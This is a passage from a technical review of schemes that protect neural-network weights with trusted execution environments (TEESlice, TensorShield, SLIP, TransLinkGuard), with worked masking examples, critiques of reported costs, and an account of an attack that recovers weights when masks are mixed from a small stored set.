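The TEE also occasionally checks the host's multiplications with the randomised test that Slalom uses. The checks catch errors, and Li and colleagues point out that without them a dishonest host could change its answers slightly, watch how the TEE's next message changed, and gradually learn about the hidden part.

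### Where the masks come from

Li and colleagues give two options for preparing the correction terms. The TEE can compute them in advance, as in Slalom, or the model's owner can compute them on a remote server and send them to the device, which uses a lot of bandwidth. They warn that no mask may be used twice in either case.

Several of the reviewers who accepted the original paper doubted that the masks were secure and practical, and asked what would happen if a busy device ran out of them. Zhang and colleagues replied that a mask drawn from a finite field and never reused is provably secure, and that the device could request a new batch when it had, say, 5% left.

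The answer on security is sound, but the one on practicality is incomplete because none of TEESlice's published timings include preparing or delivering the correction terms. ShadowNet needed 37 MB of masks to classify a single image with MobileNets. If TEESlice needed a similar amount per image, a phone would have to download 37 GB to classify a thousand photographs. A phone that depends on these downloads also can't work offline for long, and working offline is one of the main reasons to run a model on a phone.

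### How well it protects, and how fast it runs

Surrogates built against TEESlice were on average 1.23 times as accurate as the black-box baseline in the 12 tests, and 1.32 times in the 20. Membership inference did no better than random guessing. Zhang and colleagues describe this protection as equal to that of running the whole model in the TEE.

An average of 1.23 is slightly higher, but the excess probably doesn't come from leaked weights. In one variant of the test, a pure black-box attack, the attacker ignored the slices and trained the public ResNet18 on the victim's answers. On STL10 this surrogate reached 33%, compared with 22% when the victim was an ordinary ResNet18. A TEESlice model may be somewhat easier to copy from its answers, or the results may vary this much from run to run. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000, they found no statistically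 significant difference between TEESlice and the baseline.

The protected models were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. The average loss in accuracy was 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which improved because its replacement was a better network. Losses were larger on CIFAR100, where ResNet18 fell from 79.9% to 76.8% and ResNet34 from 81.0% to 76.5%. Both drops were well above the 1% tolerance set for pruning.

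The slices accounted for about 5% of the arithmetic in the 12 tests and 3.4% in the 20 tests. The tenfold reduction in overhead claimed in the abstract is relative to other partial schemes, not to running the whole model in the TEE. The next table shows speed in images per second on a desktop with an SGX processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080, with ranges covering the four datasets.

| Original network | Whole model in the TEE | TEESlice | Unprotected, on the GPU |
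|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 | 41–86 | 495 |
| ResNet18 | 7.7 | 47–65 | 289 |
| VGG16 | 1.6 | 42–73 | 103 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average speedup of 18 times over running everything in the TEE. This average overstates the method's benefit because TEESlice used ResNet18 as the backbone in every comparison, so much of the gain over VGG16 comes from replacing a heavy network with a light one. The comparison with ResNet18 is fairer. There, TEESlice was 6 to 8.5 times as fast as the fully shielded model, but still 4 to 6 times slower than the unprotected one.

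A faster GPU would barely reduce the running time, since the GPU's work took only 3% of it. The slices took 40%, moving data between the chips 36%, and the nonlinear steps 21%. The TEE also needed 32 to 64 MB of memory, according to Li and colleagues. That fits in SGX but not in the 14 MB available on ShadowNet's development board.

### From image classifiers to language models

The method resembles a common way of fine-tuning language models. LoRA, introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights alone and trains a pair of thin matrices next to each one. For a layer with weights W, the output becomes

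y = Wx + B(Ax)

where A shrinks the activation to a few numbers and B expands it again. If W is 768 by 768 and A produces four numbers, W has 589,824 weights while A and B together have 6,144, about 1% as many. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that this also changes who owns what, since many tasks can share one public base model while each keeps its own adapter, as such a pair of matrices is called.

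Li and colleagues use the adapters as slices. They rank the adapters by the total size of their weights and remove the smallest first, because the importance numbers from the original design were hard to train in models of this kind.

The harder problem is attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. It multiplies two activations together, here called q and k, where an ordinary linear layer multiplies an activation by fixed weights. With a mask on each, the host would compute

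(q + r)·(k + s) = q·k + q·s + r·k + r·s

To recover q·k, the TEE must subtract the other three terms. It can compute r·s in advance, but q·s and r·k depend on the input, and each takes as much work as q·k itself. The TEE would do less work by computing q·k directly, without the host.

Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention steps with a linear version, which multiplies the activations by fixed weights and so works with masks. They concede that linear attention performs worse, and they let training decide which steps to replace. They report no results for this substitution. The substitution also seems to conflict with TEESlice's main idea, because it adds weights that the host has to hold. If the owner trains them on private data, the host no longer has only public weights.

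The extended study's experiments are also narrower than its claims about large language models. The main tests used vision transformers, which classify images. The adapters accounted for 0.089% of the arithmetic and reduced accuracy very little, but that percentage leaves out attention and the nonlinear steps. The only language model tested was BART, on three tasks with two possible answers each. Surrogates averaged 55.5% on these tasks, compared with 56.1% for the black-box baseline and 81.5% with all the weights exposed. These are good results, but they are weak evidence about the speed or security of a chatbot, which has to repeat the whole masked computation for every token.

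### Which owners can use it

An owner has to choose TEESlice before training. An owner who has already fine-tuned all of a model's weights can't extract slices from it and must train again. This requirement is a small burden for companies that use LoRA, because they already have a frozen public model and a separate private adapter.

The more serious limit is that TEESlice suits only models whose value comes from fine-tuning. A hospital that adapts a public image classifier to its own scans can give the host the classifier and keep the private slices in the TEE. The developers who spend the most on their weights pretrain their models from scratch, so all of their weights are private and they have no public backbone to give the host. They could start from someone else's open model and train slices to make up the difference, but if their own model is much better, slices small enough for a TEE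 are unlikely to capture the improvement.

### Choosing what to hide in a finished model

In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) return to models that the owner has already trained. They agree that hiding a fixed set of layers doesn't work, but argue that hiding a small part of the model can be enough if it is the right part.

The owner scores each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's filters) by multiplying two measures. The first is how much the average weight in it helped reduce the model's errors during training. The second is how far the tensor's focus has moved from the public model's, judged by which parts of an image influence each model's decision. An important tensor that behaves as it does in the public model gets a low score, because the attacker already has it. The owner then simulates an attack and adjusts the set of hidden tensors until the surrogate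 is within about one percentage point of the black-box baseline.

Hiding about 8% of the weights was enough for ResNet18 on CIFAR100. DarkneTZ failed even when set to hide the last four layers, which hold more than 85% of the weights. Across four networks and four datasets, surrogates built against TensorShield averaged 1.03 times the black-box baseline.

TensorShield also uses masks sparingly. It can keep a hidden tensor in the TEE or send it to the host disguised, whichever is faster, and it masks only the activations that would help with membership inference. The table shows what this saves for ResNet18 on the HiKey 960, the board ShadowNet used.

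| Dataset | Whole model in the TEE | GroupCover | TensorShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 (small images) | 0.30 s | 0.93 s | 0.12 s |
| STL10 (larger images) | 1.37 s | 1.08 s | 0.63 s |

On the small images, GroupCover took three times as long as running everything in the TEE. Masking alone took 0.40 seconds, longer than the whole computation took in the TEE. TensorShield used no masks on these images. Sending work to the GPU saved time only with larger images, so a phone app that handles small inputs may be better off without masking.

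The case for TensorShield's security is weaker than the case for TEESlice's. TensorShield leaves most of the fine-tuned weights exposed, on the grounds that a particular attack fails. Sun, Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of attack to choose which tensors to hide and to test the result, so the figure of 1.03 shows that the selection worked as intended, but not that a different attack would fail. They chose which activations to mask based on what they reveal about the training data, and did not measure what the unmasked activations reveal about the hidden weights.

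## SLIP: splitting each weight matrix and masking what passes between the parts

TEESlice needs a good public model to give to the host, and a developer that has trained its own model from scratch doesn't have one. *SLIP* (2024), by Refael, Hakim and colleagues at Microsoft, proposes a scheme that doesn't need one. The owner splits selected weight matrices into a small secret part and a large part for the host, and masks the activations that pass between the two. A companion paper, *SLIP-SEC* by Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), gives formal definitions and proofs.

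The trusted side, which holds the secret part, can be a TEE, as in the earlier schemes, but Refael and colleagues mainly have in mind a cloud server working with a customer's laptop or phone. Running the whole model on the server would be safe but expensive, so they want the customer's machine to do most of the arithmetic. They assume the attacker fully controls that machine, knows the model's architecture and the protocol, and can send queries to the complete model.

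Cryptographic obfuscation is, in principle, a more direct solution. It scrambles a program so that it still runs but reveals nothing useful about its inner workings. But it is far too slow for neural networks. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that obfuscating a single AND operation on 32 bits takes 23.5 minutes and produces an 11.6 GB program, which takes 77 seconds to run.

### Splitting a matrix by strength

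SLIP splits a weight matrix W with singular value decomposition, a standard method for writing any matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

W = s_1·u_1v_1ᵀ + s_2·u_2v_2ᵀ + … + s_r·u_rv_rᵀ

Each term is a singular component, with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength s, called its singular value. The component measures how far the input points along v, multiplies that by s, and outputs the result along u. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The number of terms, r, is the rank of W, the number of independent directions it spans. The strongest component comes first.

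The matrix from the earlier examples, with rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), has two components, with strengths of about 5.40 and 0.93:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Output for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong component | (1.35, 3.27) | (1.56, 3.77) | (7.9, 9.1) |
| Weak component | (0.65, −0.27) | (−0.56, 0.23) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| Sum (W) | (2, 3) | (1, 4) | (8, 9) |

The strong component alone gives nearly the right answer for this input, and the weak one alone gives almost nothing. Engineers often compress a matrix by throwing away its weak components. SLIP gives those components to the host and keeps the strong ones secret. If k is the number of components that the owner hides, the two parts are

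W_S = the sum of the k strongest components

W_H = W − W_S

where S stands for secret and H for host.

The trusted side can store its k hidden components separately, so for a matrix with m rows and n columns, computing W_S x takes about k(m + n) multiplications, compared with mn for the full matrix. With 50 hidden components and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is about 410,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million, or 2.4%. The host stores W_H as an ordinary matrix, so it does as much work as it would for W.

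This split only makes sense if a few components contain most of what matters. Refael and colleagues plotted the singular values of several popular models and found that they fell exponentially in the important layers. The owner doesn't have to split every layer. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, each with several weight matrices (the smallest LLaMA 2 model has 32 blocks with seven matrices each). Refael and colleagues suggest choosing some of the first and later blocks, splitting every matrix in them and hiding about 50 components of each matrix. The host receives all the other blocks whole.

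### Why the activations need masks

Without masks, the trusted side would send the activation x to the host, which would return W_H x. The trusted side would add W_S x, apply the nonlinear step and send the result to the host as the input to the next layer. The host would therefore see the input and output of every split layer.

Refael and colleagues consider the worst case, in which the nonlinear step leaves its input unchanged, as ReLU does with positive numbers, or the host can reverse it. The host then knows x and y in y = Wx, but not W.

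In the small example, the input (1, 2) gives the output (8, 9). The first output number gives the host one equation for the first row of W:

W_11 + 2·W_12 = 8

If another input, (1, 1), gives (5, 5), the host has a second equation:

W_11 + W_12 = 5

Subtracting one from the other gives W_12 = 3, so W_11 = 2. The second row works the same way. The host already holds W_H, so once it knows W, it can subtract W_H to get the secret part.

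A layer with n inputs has n unknown weights in each row of its matrix, so its outputs for n linearly independent input vectors are enough to solve for all of them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, that means 4,096 activation vectors, and a language model produces one for every token it processes or generates. The activations therefore need masks even when the host's owner wrote the prompt and is allowed to see the answer.

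### The masked version

SLIP's masks work as they do in Slalom, except that the correction term involves only the host's part of the matrix. Before a run, the trusted side draws a fresh mask r for each split layer and computes

c = W_H r

During the run it sends x + r to the host, which returns W_H(x + r). The trusted side subtracts the correction term:

W_H(x + r) − c = W_H x

It computes W_S x itself, using the unmasked activation, and adds the two. If g is the nonlinear step, the output of the layer is

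g(W_S x + W_H x) = g(Wx)

As in Slalom, the protocol works with integers modulo a large prime. Rounding the strong component in the example gives a secret part with rows (1, 3) and (2, 4), which leaves rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for the host. The protocol works for any two matrices that add up to W, so rounding does not break it. The mask is again (9, 4), so the correction term is (9, −9), which is (9, 2) modulo 11.

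| Step | Where | Calculation | Result modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Trusted side | (1, 2) + (9, 4) | (10, 6) |
| Compute the host's part | Host | (1·10 + 0·6, −1·10 + 0·6) | (10, 1) |
| Unmask | Trusted side | (10, 1) − (9, 2) | (1, 10) |
| Compute the secret part | Trusted side | (1·1 + 3·2, 2·1 + 4·2) | (7, 10) |
| Add | Trusted side | (1, 10) + (7, 10) | (8, 9) |

The result is the true output, (8, 9).

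### Proving that the messages reveal nothing

Jain and colleagues use a standard method in cryptography to prove that the host learns nothing from these messages. They describe a hypothetical program, called a simulator, that has only what the host is allowed to know: the prompt, the model's final answer and the host's own part of the weights. The simulator has to produce a fake record of the whole exchange. If nobody can tell the fake from a real one, the host can't have learned anything from the real messages, because it could have produced an equally good record by running the simulator itself.

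In a real run, the host sees its own weights, one masked activation per layer, and the final answer. The simulator already has the weights and the answer, so it copies them. It replaces each masked activation with a list of random numbers of the same length. In the example, it replaces (10, 6) with one of the 121 possible pairs, chosen at random.

A fresh mask makes a real masked activation equally likely to be any of those 121 pairs, whatever the activation was, as with any one-time pad. Each layer has its own mask, so the messages reveal nothing when combined either. The real and fake records therefore follow the same probability distribution. Anything the host can work out from the real record, including facts about W_S, it could also have worked out from the fake one, which the simulator made without W_S.

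The argument holds however much computing power the host has, but like Slalom's, it requires that the trusted side never reuse a mask and that its pseudorandom generator be sound.

This result is stronger than ShadowNet's, and it holds regardless of what the attacker already knows about the weights. But it covers only the messages. The theorem would hold even if the owner gave the host the entire matrix, because the host would learn nothing more from the messages. The proof doesn't establish whether W_H itself reveals the model.

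### Layers that the owner leaves whole

The theorem in *SLIP-SEC* applies to a network in which the trusted side masks the input to every layer except the first. The first layer's input is the prompt, which the host already has.

The full protocol in the 2024 paper splits only the critical layers, and the host runs the others by itself, including their nonlinear steps. The host can't apply a nonlinear step to a masked activation, so whenever the next layer is unsplit, the trusted side sends the activation unmasked. The *SLIP-SEC* theorem doesn't cover the 2024 protocol as written, because the simulator in the proof replaces every message between layers with random numbers, and an unmasked activation isn't random. An owner who wants the guarantee has to mask every layer, which takes more computation and more messages.

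The theorem also covers only simple networks in which each linear step leads straight into a nonlinear one. Jain and colleagues write that the method extends to any layer of this form. Refael and colleagues give a two-step protocol for attention, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Catching a host that cheats

The discussion so far has been about a host that is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. A dishonest host might return wrong answers, so Jain and colleagues add a randomised test, as Slalom and TEESlice do. The test is a version of one that Freivalds published in 1977 for checking matrix multiplications.

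Before the run, the trusted side draws a secret list of random numbers z, with one number for each output of the layer, and computes v = zW_H. When the host returns an answer y for the masked activation x + r, the trusted side checks whether

z·y = v·(x + r)

A correct answer always passes the check, because both sides then equal zW_H(x + r). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the check takes about 8,000 multiplications, while repeating the host's work takes 16.8 million.

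In the example, suppose z is (3, 5). Then v is (3 − 5, 0), or (9, 0) modulo 11, and the right-hand side is 9·10 + 0·6 = 90, which is 2 modulo 11. If the host returns the correct answer, (10, 1), the left-hand side is 3·10 + 5·1 = 35, which is also 2 modulo 11. If the host returns (10, 2) instead, the left-hand side is 40, which is 7 modulo 11, so the trusted side stops the run.

A wrong answer can still pass by luck. If the host's answer is off by d, it passes only when z·d = 0. At least one entry of d is nonzero, and exactly one value of the matching entry of z makes the sum zero, whatever the other entries of z are. The host doesn't know z, so a wrong answer has a 1 in |F| chance of passing, where |F| is the number of elements in the finite field. |F| is 11 in the example and a large prime in practice.

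The trusted side can repeat the test with k independent lists, and the host must then pass all of them, which has a probability of 1/|F|^k. Over a network with L layers, the chance that the trusted side accepts a wrong final answer is at most

L / |F|^k

Here k is the number of check vectors (the random lists). The *SLIP-SEC* paper also uses k for a separate quantity, the number of singular components that the owner hides. Hiding more components does not improve this bound.

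A few check vectors are enough. With Slalom's prime of about 16.8 million and the 224 matrices of LLaMA2-7B, one check vector would limit the chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 1 in 75,000 per run, and two would limit it to about 1 in 1.3 trillion.

Jain and colleagues point out that even a cheating host receives only messages that look like random numbers, because the trusted side adds a fresh mask to each activation whether or not the activation is correct. The exception is the final answer, which the host receives unmasked, so the check mainly prevents the host from collecting answers to computations it has tampered with.

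### The assumption that the host's part is worthless

Both papers connect the security of the messages to the security of the model by defining a "safe decomposition", a split in which the host's part gives an attacker no real help in copying the model. More precisely, for any efficient attacker who has W_H for every layer, can query the complete model, and builds a surrogate of a certain quality, another efficient attacker must be able to build a surrogate of about the same quality using queries alone. Quality means the surrogate's average error on the model's task, relative to the original's.

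W_H must give the attacker no advantage over black-box queries alone. If it meets this condition, the simulator proof extends to the whole scheme. An attacker who could steal the model by taking part in the protocol could also steal it with simulated messages, and therefore with only W_H and queries. The definition of a safe split rules this out unless queries alone were enough.

The definition is looser than it looks, because "efficient" means only that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size, which allows enormous differences in running time. Suppose that W_H let an attacker copy a model with a thousand queries instead of ten million. If both attacks counted as efficient, the split could still meet the definition of safe, even though W_H made the model much easier to copy. Refael and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that machine-learning researchers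 often use a more practical standard, such as whether an attack costs much less than retraining the model from scratch.

Nobody has proved that SLIP's split is safe even in this loose sense. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that all large language models have a safe decomposition, and *SLIP-SEC* assumes this. The evidence comes from the 2024 paper's experiments on three open language models, LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small.

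### What the experiments tested

Refael and colleagues first measured how badly a model works without its strongest components. In each test, they removed some of the top components from one type of matrix in a single block and left the rest of the model intact. They measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. They repeated this for every block and averaged the results for each type of matrix.

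In all three models, there were at least a few types of matrix for which removing fewer than ten components from a single matrix, a tiny fraction of its total, raised average perplexity from about 10 to several thousand. A model with perplexity that high produces nonsense. The averages may hide large differences between blocks, since a few blocks with enormous perplexities could account for most of the rise.

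In a second experiment, Refael and colleagues skipped one, three, five or seven consecutive blocks at different positions in each model. Skipping early blocks did the most damage. Skipping the last ones also did damage, but less. They therefore recommend splitting early and late blocks rather than middle ones.

Both experiments tested the host's part as it stands, like the ShadowNet test with frozen filters, but a broken model may still be easy to repair. Refael and colleagues also tried a repair. They used LoRA to fine-tune the host's part of Phi-2 under several splits, for ten epochs (complete passes through the training data) on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers.

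This attempt failed against splits that gave the host between 92% and 97.5% of the work. The repair was easier when the host had more of the model, so the owner can increase protection by keeping more on the trusted side. The owner has to find the best setting by experimenting on the model in question.

This is the most relevant evidence for the hypothesis, but it covers only one small model, one dataset and one method of fine-tuning. The attacker in the experiment used only public data, whereas the attacker in the definition of safety can query the complete model and train on its answers. Refael and colleagues also didn't build a surrogate without the host's part for comparison, so their results don't show how close the repaired models came to the black-box baseline. The tests of TEESlice and TensorShield did include that comparison.

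The experiments also leave out models fine-tuned from a public checkpoint, where the weight-hiding schemes in the previous two sections had the most trouble. SLIP is most clearly useful for models trained from scratch. The experiments used three public models as stand-ins for these and treated their original weights as secret.

Even a perfectly safe split wouldn't stop an attacker from copying a model through its answers to queries. Refael and colleagues say that SLIP doesn't prevent this, and they describe protection against it as a long-term research problem.

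### How many components to hide

Refael and colleagues show that the owner must hide at least two components of each matrix. The directions of the components are all at right angles, so a host that holds all but one component can work out the directions of the missing one, just as knowing the directions of two edges that meet at the corner of a box gives the direction of the third. The host would then need only a few queries to find the missing component's strength.

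The appendix also claims that the missing strength follows from the trace of the matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), because the singular values add up to the trace. This is wrong for most matrices. The example matrix has a trace of 6, but its singular values add up to about 6.32. The one-component split is still weak, because a single unknown number gives very little protection.

When the owner hides k of a matrix's n singular vectors, and k is at least 2, the appendix counts n − k + 1 unknowns that linear algebra can't recover. This count falls as k grows, which would mean that hiding more of the matrix makes it easier to recover. That can't be right, so the count doesn't establish how many components are enough. The recommendation of about 50 comes from the experiments.

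### What it costs

SLIP has the same problem with correction terms as Slalom, because W_H is as large as W. Refael and colleagues say that preparing these terms takes a lot of computation and requires the trusted side to keep the original matrices. A phone's TEE can't store those matrices, although a cloud server easily can.

The SLIP paper estimates the costs for a simplified version of LLaMA 2 with only ordinary linear layers, all 4,096 by 4,096. The estimate assumes that the owner splits 70 of the 224 layers and hides 50 components in each, and that the prompt is 32 tokens long. The cloud server then does about 3.7 billion operations, compared with 240.5 billion for the whole model, so the paper claims that only 1.5% of the work stays in the cloud.

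That figure leaves out the multiplications needed for fresh correction terms. With the same settings, these take about 75 billion operations, 20 times the server work included in the estimate. When they are counted, the server does about a third of the model's total work. It can do most of this in advance, as in Slalom, but an owner trying to cut a cloud bill would save at best about two thirds of the computation and would have to weigh that against the effort of running the protocol.

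The delay estimate is also too optimistic. Refael and colleagues calculate a total of 222 milliseconds, with 150 for the customer's device, 71 for sending data and less than 1 for the server. But their formula for the amount of data gives 18.5 million numbers with these settings, while their results table lists 1.8 million. Sending 18.5 million numbers takes about 3 seconds at four bytes per number and 25 MB per second.

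They also count the 35-millisecond network delay only once. Each of the 70 split layers requires an exchange between the device and the server, and waiting for each exchange to finish before starting the next layer adds more than 2 seconds in total. The first token would therefore take over 5 seconds instead of a fifth of a second. Later tokens would need much less data but just as many exchanges.

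As Refael and colleagues suggest, a TEE inside the customer's machine would avoid the network, but it would have to get its correction terms from somewhere else. Frequent exchanges are slow even within one machine. *SLIM*, which proposes a competing scheme for language models, criticizes methods with security guarantees in general for losing a lot of time to their many interactions with the TEE.

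Refael and colleagues leave it to future work to measure the delay in a real implementation and to generate masks more efficiently. *SLIP-SEC* adds no measurements. To match its proof, an owner would have to mask every layer instead of 70, and computing the correction terms would then take about as much work as running the entire model.

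## TransLinkGuard: what happens when masks are built from a small stored set

SLIP's proof requires a fresh mask every time, and computing the correction terms takes a lot of work. Storing a few masks with their correction terms and mixing them to make new ones reduces that work, but Saini and colleagues showed that it can let an attacker recover the whole model. They modelled their target on TransLinkGuard, a scheme that protects a language model by shuffling its weights.

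### Locking a model by shuffling it

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is designed to protect fine-tuned language models on customers' own devices. A copied model should be useless on any other machine, and the owner should be able to refuse individual requests even on the authorized one. The method reorders the weights and keeps that order secret in the TEE.

The matrix from the earlier examples, with rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), turns the activation (1, 2) into (8, 9). Swapping its columns gives a locked matrix with rows (3, 2) and (4, 1). The locked matrix turns (1, 2) into (7, 6), which is wrong, but it turns the swapped activation (2, 1) into (8, 9). So the host gets correct results only if a component that stores the secret order rearranges the activation first.

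Rearranging a list takes no multiplication, which suits a slow TEE. A list of 4,096 numbers, the length in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA models, can be ordered in 4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1 ways, and Li, Xie and colleagues correctly conclude that nobody could guess the right one. But, as with a newspaper cryptogram, the number of possibilities doesn't protect against an attack that doesn't rely on guessing.

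### One layer, step by step

A transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In the classic design, the feed-forward part has two matrices with a nonlinear step such as ReLU between them. Each part then adds its input to its output and rescales the sum.

Every layer has its own secret order. The table follows an activation through one layer.

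| Step | Where | Order of the numbers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Host | This layer's secret order |
| First feed-forward matrix and ReLU | Host | Ordinary order |
| Add a mask and rearrange | TEE | Secret order, masked |
| Second feed-forward matrix | Host | Ordinary order, still masked |
| Unmask, add the feed-forward input, rescale and rearrange | TEE | The next layer's secret order |

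The host runs all of attention without help. The owner has shuffled the columns of the first attention matrices to match the incoming order, so the two shuffles cancel and attention works as usual. The owner has also shuffled the rows of the last attention matrix, which puts the result back into the secret order. This avoids the difficulty that attention caused for TEESlice, but it lets the host see most of the layer's activations unmasked.

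The TEE steps in around the second feed-forward matrix, W. If a is the activation after the ReLU, m is the mask and P is the rearrangement, the TEE sends P(a + m). The host holds the locked matrix WPᵀ, where Pᵀ undoes P, and computes

WPᵀ · P(a + m) = Wa + Wm

In the running example, which works modulo 11, a is (1, 2) and m is (9, 4), so the masked activation is (10, 6). The TEE swaps the entries and sends (6, 10). The locked matrix turns this into (38, 34), which reduces to (5, 1). The TEE then subtracts the correction term Wm, which is (8, 3), to get (8, 9).

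These are the same numbers as in the Slalom example, but here the mask hides the rearrangement rather than a, which the host computed itself. Without the mask, the host could compare a with the rearranged list and see where each number had gone. With a fresh mask, the masked list is equally likely to be any list, so it reveals nothing about the order.

The first layer must accept ordinary input and the last must produce ordinary output, so Li, Xie and colleagues define the first and last orders as unshuffled. Taken literally, this definition leaves all but one of the first layer's matrices unlocked.

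### The original tests

Li, Xie and colleagues tested five language models, the largest of them LLaMA2-7B, on 20 combinations of model and task. The attacker copied the locked weights into a surrogate model and trained it on less than 1% of the training data. On average, these surrogates were 1.01 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 2.50 times when the model was unprotected. For the best of the four older schemes tested, the figure was 1.73. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, LLaMA2-7B itself scored 42.7%, the surrogate 0.5% and the black-box baseline 1.0%.

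This attacker used the shuffled weights unchanged, much like the one in ShadowNet's own test. In a harder test, the attacker kept everything on the host and retrained each layer's second feed-forward matrix and rescaling step to do without the TEE. The GSM8K surrogate then reached 5.3%. All six surrogates in this test scored above the baseline, though most were close to it. Li, Xie and colleagues attribute the scheme's resistance to the size of the part the attacker has to replace, about a third of the network. That is a reasonable explanation of the results, but it rests on one training method and is not a proof.

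Li, Xie and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible because the TEE does less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic. This figure leaves out the work of preparing the correction terms, which the model's owner or the TEE does in advance. If the second feed-forward matrices hold a third of the weights, preparing fresh correction terms takes about a third as many multiplications as running the model. They left timing the scheme on real hardware to future work.

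### What fresh masks cost

Saini and colleagues timed two ways of obtaining the masks for LLaMA-3 8B on a server with an SGX processor and an Nvidia A100 GPU. In one, the TEE draws a fresh mask and computes the correction term while the user waits. In the other, it makes each mask by combining masks from a small stored set.

| | Fresh masks | Masks from a stored set |
|---|---|---|
| TEE memory per layer | About 224 MB | About 0.7 MB (10 vectors) |
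| Time per layer for a correction term | Over 70 ms | 0.23 ms (10 vectors) |
| Wait for the first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second, eight requests at once | 0.5 | 18.6 |

Three minutes is too long to wait for a chatbot to begin its answer, and the delay is longer for larger models. In the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the second feed-forward matrix takes up 3.25 GB per layer, and computing one correction term takes nearly a second in each of the 126 layers.

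The TEE code in these measurements used a single processor thread. Eight threads would at best cut the 187 seconds to about 23, which is still far too slow for conversation. With the stored set, the protected model produced 18 tokens per second, compared with 240 for the unprotected model. "Negligible" therefore seems the wrong word even for the fast version, at least with this implementation.

### Mixing new masks from old ones

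To use a stored set, the TEE draws K secret vectors n_1, …, n_K at startup and computes the correction term for each. Whenever it needs a mask, it picks K random numbers α_1, …, α_K and computes

m = α_1·n_1 + α_2·n_2 + … + α_K·n_K

Because multiplication by W distributes over addition, the correction term is the same mixture of the stored correction terms:

Wm = α_1·Wn_1 + α_2·Wn_2 + … + α_K·Wn_K

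The masked activation in LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 numbers and the layer's output has 4,096. With ten stored vectors, the TEE needs about 184,000 multiplications to make a mask and its correction term, while computing the correction term from scratch takes nearly 59 million.

A designer might think this safe because there are so many possible masks. Saini and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 2^31 − 1, which allows around 10^93 different mixtures of ten vectors. The TEE would practically never use the same mask twice, so the host couldn't cancel a mask by subtracting two messages that share it.

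### What a mixed mask leaves uncovered

Every mixture lies in the space spanned by the K stored vectors, which has at most K dimensions, no matter how many mixtures there are. A fresh mask of 14,336 numbers can hide the activation in all 14,336 dimensions, but a mixture of ten stored vectors can hide it in at most ten.

Three numbers are enough to show this. Suppose the TEE works modulo 11 and has stored two vectors, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3). Mixing them in the amounts α and β gives the mask (α, β, 2α + 3β). The third number always equals twice the first plus three times the second. If the host takes the masked activation and computes

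third number − 2 × first number − 3 × second number

the mask drops out, and what is left depends only on the activation. The table shows this for the activation (1, 2, 4).

| α and β | Mask | Masked activation | Result modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 9 | (5, 9, 4) | (6, 0, 8) | 7 |
| 3 and 1 | (3, 1, 9) | (4, 3, 2) | 7 |
| 10 and 4 | (10, 4, 10) | (0, 6, 3) | 7 |

The last column is always 7, even though the masked activations look unrelated and each number in them, taken alone, is uniformly random. It stays the same because 4 − 2·1 − 3·2 is −4, or 7 modulo 11. This gives the host one equation that the activation must satisfy, which cuts the possibilities from 1,331 to 121. With a fresh mask, the same sum would be equally likely to give any number from 0 to 10.

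The host doesn't know the stored vectors at first, but their pattern becomes visible as the TEE keeps using them. The host doesn't need to know K in advance either, because the rank of a growing collection of masks rises until it reaches K and then stops. Saini and colleagues confirmed that they could determine K = 10 this way.

In TransLinkGuard, the mask leaves 14,326 directions uncovered, and in those directions the TEE's message depends only on the activation and the rearrangement. The host already knows the activation in its ordinary order and lacks only the rearrangement. The message therefore exposes the rearrangement, which is worse than leaking part of an activation.

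Building masks from a fixed set isn't always a mistake. Carnival also does this, but Bruhns and colleagues rely on conditions under which the sums are hard to distinguish from random vectors. A mask confined to a ten-dimensional space is easy to distinguish from a random vector of 14,336 numbers, so no proof that relies on this difficulty could apply to it.

### What the attack recovered

Saini and colleagues recovered the secret orders exactly. Their attack failed completely until they had worked out the whole space of masks, and then it succeeded every time. The table gives the time a single-threaded program took for one layer with K = 10.

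| Model | Numbers in the masked activation | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 minutes |

At these rates, all 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours, and the 126 layers of the largest about nine days. Either would cost very little compared with training such a model.

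Shuffling doesn't change the values of the weights, so an attacker who undoes the shuffle gets the original model rather than an imitation like the surrogates in earlier sections. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the unprotected model, and ran at the full 240 tokens per second because it no longer needed the TEE. Unlike some other attacks, this one doesn't rely on comparing the disguised weights with a similar public model, so a developer that trained its model from scratch would be just as exposed.

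### Larger sets and random subsets

Storing more vectors only slows the attack. When Saini and colleagues increased K, the attack still succeeded every time, and the time it took grew in proportion to K. Memory also limits how many vectors can be stored. A TEE with 128 MB could hold at most 56 vectors per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, and fewer in practice because it needs room for other things.

Storing more vectors wouldn't solve the problem. Mixing K vectors takes K × (14,336 + 4,096) multiplications, which is more than computing a fresh correction term takes once K passes about 3,200. At that point, using stored vectors no longer saves any work, and the masks still leave more than 11,000 directions uncovered.

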